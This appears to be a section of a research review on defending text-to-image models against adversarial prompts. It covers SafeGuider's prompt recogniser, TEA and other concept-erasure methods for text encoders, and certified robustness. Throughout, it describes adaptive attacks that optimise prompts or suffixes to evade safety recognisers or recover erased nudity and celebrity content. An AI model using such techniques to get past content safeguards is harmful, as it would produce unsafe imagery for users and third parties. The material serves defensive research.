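Qi and colleagues considered attackers who know the defence and either insert extra end markers or optimise prompts against the recogniser. Extra end markers, tried in several numbers and positions, gave the attacker no advantage. The share of attacks that both passed the recogniser and produced unsafe images stayed at 0.46%.

It is unclear whether SafeGuider would detect an attack on a harmless prompt that removes the young man from a picture of a snake and a young man. Its recogniser learned to separate unsafe prompts from ordinary ones, and a picture of a snake alone is safe. The recogniser might still react to a nonsense suffix, because prompts with injected symbols lie far from ordinary captions. But all the training examples with symbols were also unsafe, so the experiments don't establish whether it responds to the strange text or to the content. Testing it on harmless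 prompts with five-character suffixes would settle the question.

The repair step would need a different goal as well. Deleting tokens could remove a suffix and restore the clean prompt exactly, an advantage over retraining the encoder. However, the search is designed to stay close to the submitted prompt's vector, and the attack has distorted that vector. If a suffix pushes text similarity below 0.5, the search will reject the clean prompt as too different. Deletion also can't restore a word that the attack replaced.

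### Removing a concept from the encoder

Concept erasure retrains a generator so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. Optimised prompts can recover erased content, so newer methods try to make the erasure withstand attacks. AdvUnlearn (2024) applied adversarial training to this problem by repeatedly searching for prompts that recover the content and training the text encoder against them. The process takes about 15 hours.

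Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, replaced the search for attack prompts with a contest between two networks. A language model wrote 50 prompts that name the concept and, for each, five anchor prompts that describe a similar scene without it. A small network called the discriminator looks at one token's vector at a time and estimates the probability $D(h)$ that the vector came from a concept prompt. The encoder learns to make the discriminator mistake concept prompts for anchors:

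$$\mathcal{L}=-\lambda_1\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\big(1-D(h_t^{c})\big)+\lambda_2\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_t^{a},\,h_t^{a,0}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_t^c$ and $h_t^a$ are the encoder's vectors for the $n$ tokens of a concept prompt and the $m$ tokens of an anchor prompt, and $h_t^{a,0}$ is the original encoder's vector for the same anchor token. The first term hides the concept, and the second keeps the vectors for ordinary prompts close to their original values. Training alternates between the discriminator and the encoder and takes about five seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

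The method changes the vectors at every token, including those for words that both prompts share, because the encoder spreads information about the concept to other positions. When Farashah and colleagues applied the first term only to the words that name the concept, the average attack success rate rose from 1.1% to 11.8%, evidently because the remaining vectors still contained enough information for the image generator to produce the concept.

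The main test, on nudity, used three existing collections of adversarial prompts. An attack counted as successful if a detector found the erased content. The CLIP score and FID are based on 5,000 ordinary captions. DES is another method that retrains the text encoder.

| Model | Method | Attack success | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 92.6% | 31.5 | |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | AdvUnlearn | 1.4% | 29.2 | 14.4 |
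| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | DES | 1.2% | 30.5 | 14.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | TEA | 1.1% | 30.7 | 14.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | None | 42.8% | 32.3 | |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | DES | 24.9% | 32.1 | 8.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | TEA | 7.5% | 31.1 | 11.0 |

On version 1.4, the three methods performed almost equally well. The percentages correspond to about 18 successful attacks for TEA, 19 for DES and 25 for AdvUnlearn, out of nearly 1,400 prompts. TEA trains faster than AdvUnlearn and affects ordinary captions less. On version 3.5, which combines two CLIP encoders with T5, TEA erased much more than DES but reduced image quality more.

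Attacks with full access to the model test robustness better than an existing collection of attack prompts, which can't adapt to a new defence. After each method had erased ten celebrities from version 1.4, one full-access attack recovered them in 2 of 50 images for TEA, 3 for AdvUnlearn and 46 for ESD, which retrains the image generator instead of the encoder. These samples are small, but the gap to ESD is too large to be chance. TEA also made 100 celebrities who should have stayed harder to recognise. Software recognised them in 82.6% of their images, down from 89.8% before erasure.

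The celebrity test can also overstate how well a method erases a person, because recognition software can't identify anyone in a picture without a face. With one celebrity erased, only 70.8% of AdvUnlearn's images of that person contained a detectable face, compared with at least 96.8% for TEA in every setting. Some of AdvUnlearn's apparent success therefore came from images with no detectable face.

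The retrained encoders also work in other generators. When Farashah and colleagues moved two of them from Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX without further training, the average attack success rate fell from 66.2% to 24.5%. The exact rates depend on an unreliable automatic detector. For one collection of prompts, it counted 67.9% of the unmodified model's images as successful attacks, while a second model rated only 11.5% of the same images unsafe.

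Erasure and robustness to changed prompts require nearly opposite things from the encoder. TEA gives different requests the same kind of vector, so the generator ignores part of what the user wrote, while LEAF preserves the user's full meaning by giving different spellings of one request the same vector. TEA's low attack success rate is therefore not evidence that its encoder would keep a snake and a young man together in a picture. Its tests show that a retrained encoder can resist attacks that defeat changes to the image generator, and that one such encoder can protect several models.

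### What a guarantee would cover

Each of these tests shows that particular attacks failed, but a stronger search might still succeed. A certificate of robustness proves that no change within a stated limit can succeed. Text-CRS provides such certificates for text classifiers against attacks that replace words with synonyms or reorder, insert or delete words. It uses randomised smoothing, which runs a classifier on many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the most common label.

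A simple version for replaced words shows how the proof works. Each copy keeps $k$ of the text's $n$ words, chosen at random, and hides the rest. If an attacker replaces $r$ words, some copies happen to hide all of them, and those copies get the same label as before. The share of votes for any label can therefore change by at most

$$\Delta = 1-\binom{n-r}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With ten words, two of them visible and one replaced, $\Delta$ is $1-36/45=0.2$. If 75% of the copies of a film review count as positive, at least 55% will still do so after the attack, whichever word the attacker chooses. The proof guarantees that the label stays the same, but not that it is right or that the changed text still means the same to a reader.

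A generated image has no such label. Two good pictures of a snake and a young man can differ in every pixel, so a majority vote over pictures generated from copies of a prompt wouldn't work, and averaging the pictures would produce a blur. One could certify the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a detector finds a man in the image. The guarantee would then apply to the detector's answer, even if that answer was wrong, and each certificate would require generating many images.

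Hiding words also works badly for prompts. For one replaced word, the formula gives $\Delta=k/n$, which is also the share of copies in which the word "man" is visible. If the model draws a man only when it sees the word, the clean prompt gets at most that share of votes, so the guarantee after an attack is $k/n-k/n=0$. A film review can lose a word because many others indicate the same verdict, but a prompt often names each object only once.

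Random noise on the encoder's vectors would avoid this problem, since it does not hide whole words. The certificate would then cover every vector within a certain distance, but small edits can move the vectors a long way. Judging by the average similarities in Abad Rocamora and colleagues' test, one edited character moves the summary vector by about 94% of its length with the original encoder and 52% with LEAF, if the vectors are equally long. A robust encoder would make such a certificate easier to obtain, but the distance to cover would still be large.

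Farashah and colleagues prove a weaker kind of guarantee for erasure. Let $R_c$ and $R_a$ be the probabilities that a concept prompt and an anchor prompt produce the erased content, and let $\Delta_{\mathcal H}$ be the largest difference that any classifier in a family $\mathcal H$ can find between the two sets of vectors. Then

$$R_c \le R_a + \Delta_{\mathcal H}$$

The image generator sees only the vectors, so if nothing in them separates the two kinds of prompt, the generator can't treat them differently. However, the bound applies to the average over a distribution of prompts, and an attacker looks for the exceptions. The family $\mathcal H$ must also include classifiers that reflect how the generator responds to each vector. Farashah and colleagues measured the separation with a linear classifier on averaged token vectors, which can miss differences that the generator would use. Their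 measurements show that the two sets moved closer together but don't quantify the remaining risk.
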